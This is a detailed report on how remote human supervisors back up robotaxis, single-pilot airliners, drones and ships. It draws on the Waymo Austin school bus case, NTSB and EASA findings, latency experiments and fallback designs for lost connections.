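About five weeks later, Waymo told Markey that its software is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies gave some assurance of this kind and argues that the Austin case casts doubt on it. Zoox gave an especially sweeping one, telling Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

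Waymo's assurance could be true as worded and still have offered no protection in Austin. The agent did not suggest a path. They answered a question of fact, and the software then chose to drive on. It could have rejected the answer only if it had good enough evidence of its own that the signals were active, but it had asked for help with precisely that point. A car can check whether a suggested path runs into a cyclist, because it can still see the cyclist. It is much less able to check the answer to a question that it could not settle alone. (No software can detect a conflict with reality directly, only a conflict with what its sensors and programming tell it about reality.)

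The car did not have to choose between obeying and ignoring the agent. It could have combined the answer with its own evidence. Suppose that the software had put the chance of active signals at 90%, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals were active would be

(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.083

or about 1 in 12. If the software had started at 50%, the same answer would have brought the chance down to 1 in 100.

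Waiting for a bus that has switched off its signals wastes a little time, but passing one that is loading children could kill a child, so a 1 in 12 chance is far too high. The car could stay put and ask a second agent. If that agent also said "No", the chance would fall to about 1 in 1,100, provided the agents' errors were independent. If both agents saw the same unclear picture, the second answer would lower the chance by much less.

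#### Overseas staff and licences

Markey's office also used the case to question the agent's driving licence and the speed of the connection. It is more broadly concerned that about half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, where Waymo requires a local licence rather than an American one. It argues that these agents may not know American road rules, and that distance adds delay and security risks.

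The Austin case is weak evidence for that concern, because the agent was in Michigan and had to recognise a bus and its signals, not know Texas law. An ordinary transmission delay of a fraction of a second is also unlikely to explain the agent's mistake, since the car had stopped for the bus before it sent the question and the stop arms were still out when it drove on. A frozen or badly outdated picture could have misled the agent, but the NTSB has not reported one.

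None of this shows that overseas staffing is safe. Waymo says it trains its overseas agents on local road rules and reserves the most complex emergencies for staff in the United States. But the school bus question could be dangerous without looking like an emergency. A company that sorts requests by difficulty could send a simple yes-or-no question to its less specialised agents even when the wrong answer would put a child at risk.

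#### The same violation with the opposite cause

Waymo cars had already passed stopped school buses in the autumn of 2025, for a different reason. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes these incidents to a software release that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a bus, wrongly concluded that they were blocking it and drove on to let it through. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17.

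The filing does not mention remote staff, and a car whose software registered no doubt about moving off would not have requested their help. A rule requiring approval before passing any stopped school bus would have given someone a chance to catch the mistake. But in January the car did request help, and the person who responded got it wrong. Approval is a good remedy for faulty software only if the approvers are reliable at the particular judgement they have to make.

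The NTSB began looking into another Austin case, from March 25 (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because most of the school bus incidents happened after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

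It is not publicly known how many of the later incidents involved a wrong answer from a remote supervisor. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause for the January case. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Waymo could also have suspended service while school buses were running, a remedy that did not depend on any agent's judgement. The Austin school district asked it to do so in November 2025. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Its chief safety officer later said that the company's cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, more safely than human drivers. If that is right, a suspension could have put more human drivers on the road near buses, but it would have prevented this failure while engineers found the cause.

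### Misuse of the control channel

An intruder who takes over a supervisor's account or connection may be able to do whatever the supervisor can, which is a strong argument for granting supervisors fewer powers. Aurora told Markey that its trucks do not allow remote control of steering, braking or acceleration, so neither its staff nor outsiders can drive them remotely.

Advice-only channels still need protection from intruders. In Austin, a single false "No" from a remote agent was enough to send the car past the bus, and the same answer from an intruder would have had the same effect. The software can reject false advice from either source, but it can also fail to recognise that the advice is false.

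The letters to Markey describe several other defences. May Mobility requires the vehicle and the remote software to prove their identities to each other with digital certificates. Its system also blocks expired commands, which should help against someone recording a genuine command and resending it later. Zoox uses a private wireless network. Tesla and Waymo require staff to log in with a physical security device and other credentials. Nuro gave few details, saying that publishing them could help attackers. That is reasonable, but outsiders must then rely on the company's word or an independent audit. Waymo says that an outside audit of its remote assistance programme covered cybersecurity.

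Encryption and logins do little to stop an authorised employee from misusing their access, so a company has to limit what each person can do. Such limits also reduce the harm from honest mistakes. Waymo gives each agent's account only the functions for which that agent has passed training, and agents cannot change their own permissions. Tesla's operators cannot choose which car to connect to, because internal software assigns them to one that needs help. Tesla also says that direct control must begin from a standstill, after the car has checked the connection and its own condition.

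Even a stop command needs strong safeguards, because an intruder who could send it to a whole fleet might block roads across a city, trap ambulances and leave cars standing in fast traffic. A company could let one agent stop one car immediately but require two people to approve stopping many at once. This would slow the response to a fault across the fleet, so the company might allow exceptions for faults it had defined in advance.

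Markey's office adds that overseas centres may fall under foreign laws rather than American data-protection and security requirements. That could affect how easily a company or government can investigate an insider. But against an outsider with stolen credentials, who could be anywhere, the account's permissions and the limits in the car matter more than where the agent sits.

### Matching the power to the failure

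Each additional power allows new mistakes and new misuse, so a company should start with the failure it wants to remedy and grant the least power that would work. The choice depends heavily on whether the car is moving, as a recent recall shows. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 because cars could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them. Only someone who was already watching could order such a car to stop, preferably somewhere safer than the construction zone.

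| Type of failure | Least power that would remedy it | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| A stopped car cannot find a way round an obstacle | Advise | Software that can check the suggested path for people and objects |
| A stopped car is unsure what it is seeing, such as a bus's signals | Advise | A second opinion before the car acts on an answer that could be dangerous if wrong |
| A stopped car is about to move when it should stay put | Approve | A rule, fixed in advance, about which movements need approval |
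| A moving car has not recognised a danger ahead | Stop | Someone already watching, enough time and a safe place to stop |
| A car has stopped somewhere dangerous and its software has no way out | Drive, at very low speed | A clear view around the car, and working steering and brakes |
| A collision is only a second or two away | No remote power is dependable | Automatic braking on the car |
| The supervisor is mistaken, or an intruder is sending commands | No extra power for the supervisor | Limits in the car on what any remote command can make it do |

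## Taking over when the people and automation on site both fail

A supervisor with enough power to prevent an accident must still take over in time, sometimes from a person who is still operating the system. Airliners are the best-studied case. Two pilots fly each large one today, and researchers have asked whether one pilot could manage with better automation and help from a pilot on the ground. The lone pilot and the autopilot would share control. If the pilot collapsed and the autopilot could not land the aircraft, only the ground pilot could help.

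### The takeover, step by step

*Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, by Matessa, Strybel and colleagues, describes how a takeover might go, as part of NASA's research on the idea. In their scenario, a dispatcher who is also a qualified pilot gets an alert that the captain of a flight is unwell. The captain says she may have mild food poisoning. Her heart rate and blood pressure are normal, so the flight continues. Half an hour later the cockpit cameras detect vomiting, and the captain does not answer the dispatcher's call. A flight attendant cannot reach her either. Then another alert shows that she has missed inputs expected at that stage of the flight, and the dispatcher concludes that she is incapacitated.

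The dispatcher passes all other flights to colleagues, takes command and unlocks the cockpit door from the ground so that the cabin crew can move the captain. The flight then continues to its destination under the dispatcher's control.

A remote takeover has six steps. Someone detects that the people and automation on site can no longer cope, and someone authorized to do so declares it. Authority passes to the remote supervisor, who works out what is happening, acts, and eventually hands control back.

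This scenario is relatively easy because the problem develops slowly, the aircraft works perfectly, and somebody on board can check on the captain, which may be impossible on a cargo flight. Pilots also rarely become completely unable to work. Matessa and colleagues cite a US study that found 39 cases in six years, or one per 2.2 million flying hours.

When a pilot does become incapacitated, a second pilot is extremely valuable. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) states that in the United States in the 1980s, pilots became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Over the same period, charter and other on-demand flights had 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all of them on flights with a single pilot.

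### What starts a takeover

A takeover is easiest when the pilot asks for help, because the pilot has invited the supervisor in and can explain the problem, so nobody disputes who is in charge. Asking early also helps. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), examined a related plan in which one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other sleeps on board. In simulator tests of a passenger's medical emergency, pilots who called their colleague back early had a lower workload than those who waited. But a pilot who has fainted can't ask for help, and a confused pilot may not realize they need it.

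The supervisor's own judgement can cover both of those cases, as long as they are watching. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 study that simulated subtle incapacitation in one member of a crew. The other pilot took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. A pilot in the next seat can see a colleague sweat or change colour and ask about it, whereas a supervisor on the ground has to do this through a camera and a radio.

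An automatic trigger does not need anyone to be watching. One model is the dead-man's device on a train, which reacts when the driver stops responding. A cruising airliner may need no input for long periods, so the system would have to prompt the pilot at intervals. If it did so every 10 minutes and allowed 30 seconds for a response, it would take five and a half minutes on average to detect that the pilot had collapsed. To match the human colleague's 90 seconds, it would have to prompt the pilot every two minutes. Few pilots would tolerate 75 prompts in the two and a half hours they might spend alone under the EASA plan.

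Sensors could reduce the number of questions. For example, cameras can measure how much a pilot's eyes close, but Rutten and colleagues doubt that this works reliably in all lighting or through sunglasses. They found no single instrument that could measure every kind of incapacitation.

Real collapses are so rare that even a very accurate monitor could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor detects every collapse but raises one false alarm per 100,000 flying hours. With one real case per 2.2 million hours, 22 of every 23 alarms would be false. If there is time, remote supervisors should therefore respond to an alarm by asking questions before anyone takes control, as in the food poisoning scenario.

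### A pilot who is conscious but wrong

None of these triggers deals well with a pilot who is awake and answering but doing the wrong thing. This is much more common than a collapse. In a survey for the EASA project, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, which is thousands of times the rate of complete incapacitation. The comparison is rough because the survey did not define "subtle", many of the answers probably describe tiredness, and the survey could not count cases that nobody noticed.

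Healthy pilots make serious mistakes too. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues put 36 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator and gave some of them a hydraulic leak. One captain flying alone selected the wrong autopilot mode and lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before he noticed. The leak disconnected the autopilot of a first officer flying alone, who then became absorbed in his checklists. His aircraft descended 12,000 feet over almost ten minutes before he switched on the other autopilot.

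Both pilots landed safely. The first officer had clearance to descend, so a computer comparing his altitude with his clearance would not have raised an alarm. A person listening in might have asked who was flying the aircraft, and that would probably have been enough. Many mistakes of this kind need a second opinion rather than an override.

An override becomes important when the pilot ignores the question or confidently gives a wrong answer. A pilot who intended to crash could pass every automatic check of alertness. But a steep dive may also be the right response to smoke or a loss of cabin pressure, and the supervisor may not be able to tell such a dive from an attempt to crash.

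In April 2012, NASA gathered about 70 specialists, who disagreed about when, how and whether to take command from the pilot. Johnson, in *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*, describes this as perhaps the most controversial question they discussed. Some thought the problem made single-pilot flight infeasible, while others thought people were exaggerating it. Most believed that health monitoring and better medical examinations could address it, but the group identified mental incapacitation as a particular challenge.

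Many pilots oppose letting the ground override the cockpit. ALPA, a North American pilots' union, warns that attackers could jam the connection or use it to commandeer an aircraft, and that encryption could delay commands by seconds. If an override can stop a suicidal pilot, an intruder on the ground could also use it against a sane pilot who is trying to stop them. An override also changes who is in charge. Matessa and colleagues leave the final decision with the captain unless the captain is incapacitated, which gives great power to whoever can declare the captain incapacitated.

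A narrower override would be less dangerous. For example, one supervisor might be able to level the aircraft and hold it on a safe course, but two would have to agree to lock the pilot out completely, as they would to stop a whole fleet of cars. Near the runway, though, there may be no time to consult a second supervisor.

### Fighting over the controls

Even when a takeover is justified, the person or machine losing control may not let go. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, distinguish three strengths of authority:

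- **Access** lets someone use the controls, but not take them from anyone else.
- **Pre-emptability** lets them take the controls from the other party whenever they need to.
- **A control guarantee** means that once they have the controls, the other party cannot take them back.

If a ground pilot had only access, an unconscious captain slumped over the controls could block the rescue. If the ground pilot had a control guarantee, nobody in the cockpit could correct the ground pilot's mistakes. If the ground pilot and the captain both had pre-emptability, they could keep taking control from each other indefinitely.

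Tessier and Dehais describe an experiment on this last situation, run at ISAE, a French aerospace institute. Thirteen people each supervised a robot that was searching for targets. When the robot found one, the operator took control to identify it. The experimenters then triggered a battery failure, which made the robot head back to base by itself. The battery icon changed colour, the mode label blinked and the words "Back to base" appeared, but nine of the 13 operators missed all of this. They kept trying to identify the target while the robot tried to return to base. Eye tracking showed that they had not looked at the relevant parts of the screen.

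In a second experiment, with 11 operators, the display replaced the video for four seconds with a message about the battery. Nine operators gave up control immediately. The other two understood the message but thought they had enough time to finish.

A supervisor absorbed in an emergency may miss ordinary alarms, and interrupting what they are looking at can work much better. But this would be dangerous for someone driving a car remotely, because even at Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels about 18 metres in four seconds.

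Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested a more cooperative arrangement in which either the operator or the software could switch a robot between remote driving and autonomous navigation. The software switched modes when a running measure of performance suggested a switch was needed.

In a simulated disaster, letting either the operator or the software switch control worked better than letting only the operator do it. The robot navigated better, and operators did better at a demanding second task and had a lower workload. But when Chiou and colleagues tried it with a physical robot, the operator and the software came into conflict over control. They also concluded that such software needs to take better account of context. For example, an operator who deliberately creeps past rubble to look for survivors may look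 like one who is driving badly. These results support letting either side start a switch, but a backup also needs a rule for who prevails when they disagree.

### Joining late

A supervisor who joins late has to build situation awareness: knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The pilot on board has had the whole flight to do this. A newcomer may not know which warnings are old, what the pilot has already tried or how much fuel is left, and has to find out while the situation is changing. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues observe that operators are usually out of the loop when they have to take over a problem the automation cannot handle.

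NASA ran a series of simulator experiments on how well pilots could work together from a distance. According to Johnson, the first compared how crews sitting side by side and crews in separate rooms, connected by an open microphone, handled difficult diversions. Their measured performance differed little, but the separated pilots were more often confused about what their partner was doing. NASA then gave crews shared charts, video of each other and panels that showed who was responsible for each task. Crews with the captain in the cockpit and the other pilot at a ground station managed every flight successfully, although they still preferred to sit together.

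Brandt, Lachter and colleagues (2015), in *Pilot situation awareness and its implications for single pilot operations*, directly tested the effect of joining a flight late. Thirty-five commercial pilots each acted as the ground operator in six scenarios over the Rocky Mountains. A captain, played by a member of the research team, asked for help with a problem such as a failed hydraulic pump or a critically ill passenger, and the two then had to divert to another airport. In a third of the scenarios, the operator had never seen the flight. In another third, they had been monitoring it along with nine others, and in the rest they had also spoken to its captain.

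Operators who joined without any preparation answered about as many questions about the situation correctly as the others did, and they answered faster than those who had monitored the flight without speaking to its captain (5.0 seconds against 6.7). The operators' ratings of safety and of their own effectiveness did not differ significantly between the three conditions. When the pilots compared the arrangements afterwards, they rated joining without preparation as slightly safer. Some said they had found it hard to stop thinking about the other aircraft.

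This is encouraging, but the task was easier than rescuing an aircraft whose pilot has collapsed. The captain was healthy, could explain the problem and kept flying in the meantime. The operators had good displays and had spent about three and a half hours training on them that day. Brandt and colleagues warn that even the short time their operators needed could be too long in an aborted landing or takeoff. The study found no difference among 35 pilots, but a sample that small could have missed one.

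In six runs of Kramer and colleagues' hydraulic leak scenario, the captain was resting, cut off from the sights and sounds of the cockpit, and returned two minutes after the alarm. These crews took about three times as long to start the right checklist as full crews, who took 0.9 minutes on average, but the enforced two-minute wait accounts for the difference. One poor handover did cause errors. The first officer did not tell the returning captain where to start in the checklist, and the captain missed two items. One was switching off the hydraulic pumps, and leaving them on could have led to a fire in a real aircraft.

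Handing control back carries the same risk. The supervisor has to explain what they changed, what still doesn't work and who now has the controls. Rutten and colleagues report that crews struggled to work as a team again after an emergency interrupted one pilot's rest. They recommend that aircraft systems summarise what has happened in the meantime. They also note that people who have just woken up tend to overestimate how well they can perform, so a pilot who claims to have recovered may not have. Before handing back to automation, the supervisor needs to know that whatever made it fail has gone.

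### Hours of watching

A supervisor who watches from the start avoids having to join late, but can fall into automation complacency, as a safety driver can. Watching closely brings no reward, and trouble seems less likely with every quiet hour. Rutten and colleagues cite evidence that attention lapses more often when people are bored and that pilots' alertness falls most during monotonous cruise. They caution that research on boredom is scarce and relies on people's own ratings. In the EASA project's simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period when one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

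A supervisor on the ground may have even less to do, and must then go from idleness to handling an emergency within moments. Rutten and colleagues say that nobody understands well enough how this affects performance. A quiet night could also make both the pilot and the supervisor drowsy, which would be a common-cause failure. Regular work on the flight, such as handling the radio, might keep the supervisor more alert.

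Researchers are still gathering evidence on remote supervisors' attention. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes a simulation of San Francisco Bay Area routes in which NASA and the aircraft developer Wisk measured a supervisor's response times, situation awareness and workload.

### EASA's conclusions

EASA's project on single-pilot operations ended in 2025 without supporting smaller crews. It concluded that nobody could adequately show that one pilot was as safe as two in current cockpits. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), EASA needs more research and new technology before it can recommend going ahead.

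In the plan where a second pilot sleeps on board, the main gaps were detecting incapacitation, replacing the second pilot's checks and coping with sleep inertia, the grogginess that can impair people for up to 35 minutes after they wake. For a lone pilot backed up by a ground operator, Rutten and colleagues identified the main problems as the security and reliability of the connection and the operator's performance.

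These conclusions do not show that smaller crews are dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems in development, and some results were reassuring. In one test, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a pilot's rest. But having two pilots is a safeguard with a strong record, so it is reasonable to ask anyone who wants to remove one for proof. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, goes further and argues that automation cannot replace the second pilot without compromising safety.

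An awake supervisor on the ground does have one clear advantage over a pilot asleep on board, because a loss of cabin pressure would not affect the supervisor's breathing. If an aircraft suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, realise what was happening and put on a mask within that time.

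### A time budget for one emergency

Suppose a lone pilot collapses while flying the approach to a runway by hand, and the aircraft keeps descending at 700 feet per minute. The table compares a supervisor who joins after an alarm with one who is already connected and following the approach. The 90-second detection time is the human colleague's average in the 1971 study, and the other times are assumptions.

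| Step | Joins after an alarm | Already following the approach |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that the pilot is not responding | 90 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Check and declare it | 60 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Transfer authority | 20 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Understand the situation | 60 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Act | 10 seconds | 3 seconds |
| **Total** | **240 seconds** | **20 seconds** |

In 240 seconds the aircraft would descend 2,800 feet. If the pilot collapsed below that height, a supervisor who joined after an alarm would be too late to count as a backup. Better displays alone would not solve this, because even if the supervisor understood the situation instantly, the other steps would take three minutes, or 2,100 feet of descent.

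The supervisor who was already connected would need only about 230 feet, plus some room to level off. Matessa and colleagues call this person a "harbor pilot", after the local pilots who guide ships into port. The harbor pilot would contact the captain well before the descent, learn the plan, and then handle the radio and flight computer all the way to the gate. Brandt and colleagues suggest providing such help for every takeoff and landing, since these are predictable and the most dangerous parts of a flight. This would require more staff, but supervisors would have situation awareness before they needed it and something to do in the meantime.

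Below about 230 feet, even a harbor pilot would be too slow, and any connection delay would raise that height. Only automation on the aircraft could act in time, by landing or by climbing away. Rutten and colleagues conclude that a large airliner with one pilot would in practice have to be able to fly itself, with the pilot there to make decisions nobody had foreseen.

During cruise, a delay of 240 seconds is usually harmless as long as the autopilot keeps the aircraft steady. If the autopilot has failed too, the supervisor may take over too late. If an aircraft at 36,000 feet lost height as fast as Kramer and colleagues' captain did, it would reach sea level in six minutes. After the 240-second delay, the supervisor would have two minutes left to recover it, and less over mountains.

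## Staying safe when the connection is slow or lost

The time budget for the collapsed pilot did not include any connection delay. Real connections have latency, the time that information or a command takes to reach the other end, and they sometimes fail. A remote supervisor therefore always acts on slightly old information, and the system needs a plan for when no information or commands get through.

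### Where the delay comes from

Suppose a remote operator is watching a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when a child steps into the road. The table shows the time until the car brakes, based on assumed values.

| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Camera captures the image | 30 ms | 0.4 m |
| Car's computer compresses (encodes) the video | 40 ms | 0.6 m |
| Network carries the video to the operator | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
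| Operator's computer decodes and displays it | 50 ms | 0.7 m |
| Operator notices the child and presses the brake | 1,000 ms | 13.9 m |
| Network carries the command back | 50 ms | 0.7 m |
| Car applies its brakes | 100 ms | 1.4 m |
| **Total** | **1,350 ms** | **18.8 m** |

The equipment accounts for 350 ms and almost 5 metres. The remaining second is human reaction time, which a driver in the car would also need. Someone who first had to make sense of the scene would take much longer. At the same speed, the car travels 4.2 metres during a 300 ms delay and 6.9 metres during a 500 ms delay.

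Other parts of a remote driving system can be slower than the network, so a faster network doesn't always help much. Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, measured about 413 ms between a turn of their simulator's steering wheel and the resulting change on screen, before they added any network delay. In a test of a real car, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the response to a steering command took up to 750 ms, largely because of the car's own steering system. The researchers considered the car safe to drive remotely only below 20 km/h.

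### How much delay a remote driver can handle

*Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023), a thesis, includes a much-cited 2019 experiment in which 28 people drove a simulated car using three screens, a steering wheel and pedals. They followed a winding road, weaved between pylons and parked between other cars. They did each task with 0, 150 and 300 ms of delay added in each direction. The simulator itself added about 67 ms, so the total delays were about 67, 367 and 667 ms.

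With the larger delay, average speed between the pylons fell from 20 to 15 km/h, and the car's position in the lane varied about a third more. On the winding road, speed fell from 38 to 31 km/h, and lane position again became less steady. Delay had no significant effect on parking, which was done at about 4 km/h. The smaller delay did little harm on the winding road, but between the pylons it made people drive more slowly and steer more sharply. Their ratings of overall workload rose from 4.5 with no added delay to 7.5 with the smaller delay and 13 with the larger.

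Neumeier concludes that trained operators could probably cope with round-trip delays below 300 ms. The participants were new to remote driving, so professionals might do better. But the simulated roads had no other traffic, which made the task easier than driving in a city.

In this experiment, driving clearly deteriorated when people faced 300 ms of latency in each direction, or 600 ms in total. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the experiment as evidence that 300 ms of latency can make remote driving dangerous. The original paper's abstract also gives the figure as "about 300 ms", so the result is easy to misread by a factor of two.

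Later experiments found that people's control worsened at similar or slightly shorter delays. In *Effects of simulated time delay on teleoperators' performance in inter-urban conditions*, 72 people driving at higher speeds followed another car round a curve less steadily with a delay of 250 ms, but not with 150 ms. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a small robot first became significantly slower and less accurate at delays between 200 and 300 ms.

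Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested 25 people with total delays of roughly 500 to 700 ms. With the longer delay, their speed hardly changed, but they corrected their steering more often. They also crashed about 2.3 times as often, though crashes were so rare that the data fit anything from a 30% fall to a more than sevenfold rise. People reported more effort when the long delay was combined with poor video. The heart measurements are harder to trust because the results table shows both heart rate and the time between beats rising with delay, when the time between beats should fall as heart rate rises.

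Software can tolerate even less delay than people. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, had a program remotely steer a simulated car at 30 km/h, using only delayed video. It completed every route when the video was 150 ms late, but fewer than half when it was 225 ms late. The car moves only 0.6 metres in those extra 75 ms, but the program saw its errors too late, so it overshot the middle of the lane, corrected too late again and began to weave. A delay in the commands made this worse. The program did not try to predict where the car would be, which might have helped. Still, the result suggests that quick reactions may not be enough for an AI system in a distant data centre to drive well.

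Delay also varies from moment to moment. Neumeier measured German mobile networks from moving cars and found that the networks could support remote driving in principle, but varied too much to rely on at all times. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier findings that people cope better with a small, steady delay than with a highly variable one. This seems plausible, because a driver can learn to steer a fixed fraction of a second early. Neumeier's experiment did not confirm these findings, but it was a weak test because it compared steady and varying delays on different roads. Software can smooth the variation by holding back video that arrives early, but this makes the average delay longer.

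The simplest remedy is to slow down, and Neumeier designed an algorithm that recommends lower speeds as latency rises. If a driver takes t seconds to react and the car brakes at a m/s², its stopping distance from speed v is

vt + v²/2a

With a one-second reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 30 metres to stop. An extra half-second of latency raises that to 37 metres. Slowing to 43 km/h brings it back to 30 metres.

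### Why advice can arrive later

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also asked the seven driverless-vehicle companies for their latency and published the answers as one-way figures.

| Company | Reported one-way latency | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | 2.1 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | 3.5 m |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | 1.4–1.9 m; 6.9 m |
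| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.8 m |
| Motional, car to staff | 300 ms | 4.2 m |
| Motional, staff to car | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | 4.6 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure | – |

These numbers are hard to compare because a company could count only the network or the whole path from camera to screen. Tesla's gap is the most important because, of the seven companies, only Tesla has staff who steer and brake.

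A delay of a few hundred milliseconds matters much less for a remote adviser than for a remote driver. Every delay affects a remote driver's steering, whereas a car with a remote adviser steers itself and can still brake for a cyclist using its own fresh sensor data. If an adviser takes 10 seconds to study a scene and answer a question, working from abroad might add 100 ms in each direction. That lengthens the wait by only 2%, and the car is often standing still. A queue at the remote centre could add a much longer delay.

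A remote agent's advice becomes dangerous when the scene changes before the car acts on the advice and the car cannot detect the change itself. "The fallen tree blocks both lanes" will probably still be true in a minute, but "The bus has switched off its signals" could be false a second later if the driver sees another child running to catch the bus and turns them back on. The agent could then answer correctly and still send the car past a stopped school bus.

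Engineers can give each answer an expiry time, counted from when the camera took the picture rather than when the agent replied. This requires the clocks at both ends to agree. Khalil and Kwon synchronised their computers and hid the sending time in a small patch of each video frame, which let the receiving software measure the frame's age. Operators also need protection from stale video, because a frozen picture of an empty road looks just like a live one.

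Expiry times are not enough when a fact can change faster than a person can answer, because every answer will arrive after it has expired. The car then needs its own way to check that fact as it moves, or a person who keeps watching and can stop it. Zoox assured Markey that its robotaxi would not act on unsafe guidance, explicitly including guidance based on stale video or audio, but the car can avoid doing so only when its sensors can pick up whatever has changed.

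### When the connection drops

The system and the remote centre can detect a lost connection by sending each other a short message, often called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. Both need to check for these messages, since a connection can fail in only one direction, leaving an operator who can still send commands but receives no information from the system.

Suppose a car is sent ten heartbeats a second and the network loses 1% of them at random. If the car treats the connection as lost after three missed heartbeats, it reacts in 0.3 seconds but has a false alarm about every 28 hours. If it waits for five, it reacts in 0.5 seconds and has a false alarm about every 280,000 hours. Real losses come in clusters, for example when a lorry blocks the signal, so the true rate of false alarms would be much higher. Engineers would have to measure the gaps between heartbeats on the roads where the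 cars drive.

How long the car should then wait depends on what the connection was being used for. If someone was driving the car remotely, it should start braking almost at once unless its own software can take over safely, because even at Tesla's limit of 10 mph it covers 4.5 metres every second. If the car was driving itself with the supervisor on standby, it can keep going. Stopping for a 20-second gap in a tunnel would probably be more dangerous than carrying on to the exit. During a longer gap, the car could slow down and avoid difficult junctions while it looked for a good place to stop.

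Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars typically pull over if they cannot reach remote staff in time. His office takes this as a sign that the cars depend on those staff, and adds that the plan works only if a car can reach the roadside without help. The second point is stronger, because a car that called for help when it could not find a path may not find one to the kerb either. That car needs a simpler fallback, such as staying where it is with its hazard lights on while the company sends someone.

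When the connection returns, the car should discard any commands that were waiting in the network, since they were meant for a scene that has since changed. It should also wait until the connection has been stable for a while before relying on it. Otherwise, an intermittent signal could make the car repeatedly stop and start.

#### Drones and ships

A drone in the air cannot pull over to the roadside as a car can. Manufacturers commonly program drones that lose contact to hover for a while, fly back to where they took off, or land. Each choice can fail. Hovering drains the battery, and landing at once could put the drone on a road or in a crowd. Flying back requires enough charge and a route clear of obstacles, and the takeoff point may have moved if it was on a boat.

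Wind also affects whether a drone can get home. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second needs five minutes to return from 3 km away in still air, but ten minutes against a wind of 5 metres per second, so it has to keep recalculating whether it can still make the trip. Radio interference could also block both the control link and the satellite signals that the drone uses to navigate, which would cut off the supervisor and disable the fallback of flying home at the same time.

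A large ship may need kilometres to stop, and it then drifts with the wind and current. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe notes that researchers on the earlier MUNIN project wanted ships to stop if they lost contact with the shore, but argues that the best response depends on where the ship is. In mid-ocean, with no other vessel within 30 nautical miles, the ship might as well stay on course for a while and wait for the connection to return. In a busy shipping lane in the English Channel, it should check for vessels coming up behind on its right and leave the lane. It could then hold its position with its engines or drop anchor, while broadcasting recorded radio warnings and hoisting signals.

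Porathe also suggests keeping a copy of the ship's decision-making software on shore and feeding it the same information as the original. If the connection failed, the copy would keep simulating the voyage so that the operator could follow what the ship was probably doing. This might work well for short gaps in an uneventful voyage. But if a fire on board had cut the connection, the copy would still show the ship sailing normally. The display would need a clear label marking it as a prediction and giving the age of the last real data. The idea comes from a concept paper written without interviews or trials.

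### When the safe manoeuvre causes the harm

Pulling over by default can cause harm. In the Cruise crash, the car dragged the pedestrian while pulling over. The connection was available, but the car moved off without waiting for anyone to use it. It reached 7.7 mph with her trapped underneath, and according to Koopman it might have dragged her up to 100 feet if a wheel had not started to spin.

One of the car's side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, which was evidence that something was wrong. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them.

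Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier incidents in which stranded Cruise cars blocked traffic may have encouraged the company to make its cars clear the road quickly. Clearing the road is usually sensible, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way, which is doubtful after a collision. Koopman wants the car to move again only after it has received remote approval and has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it.

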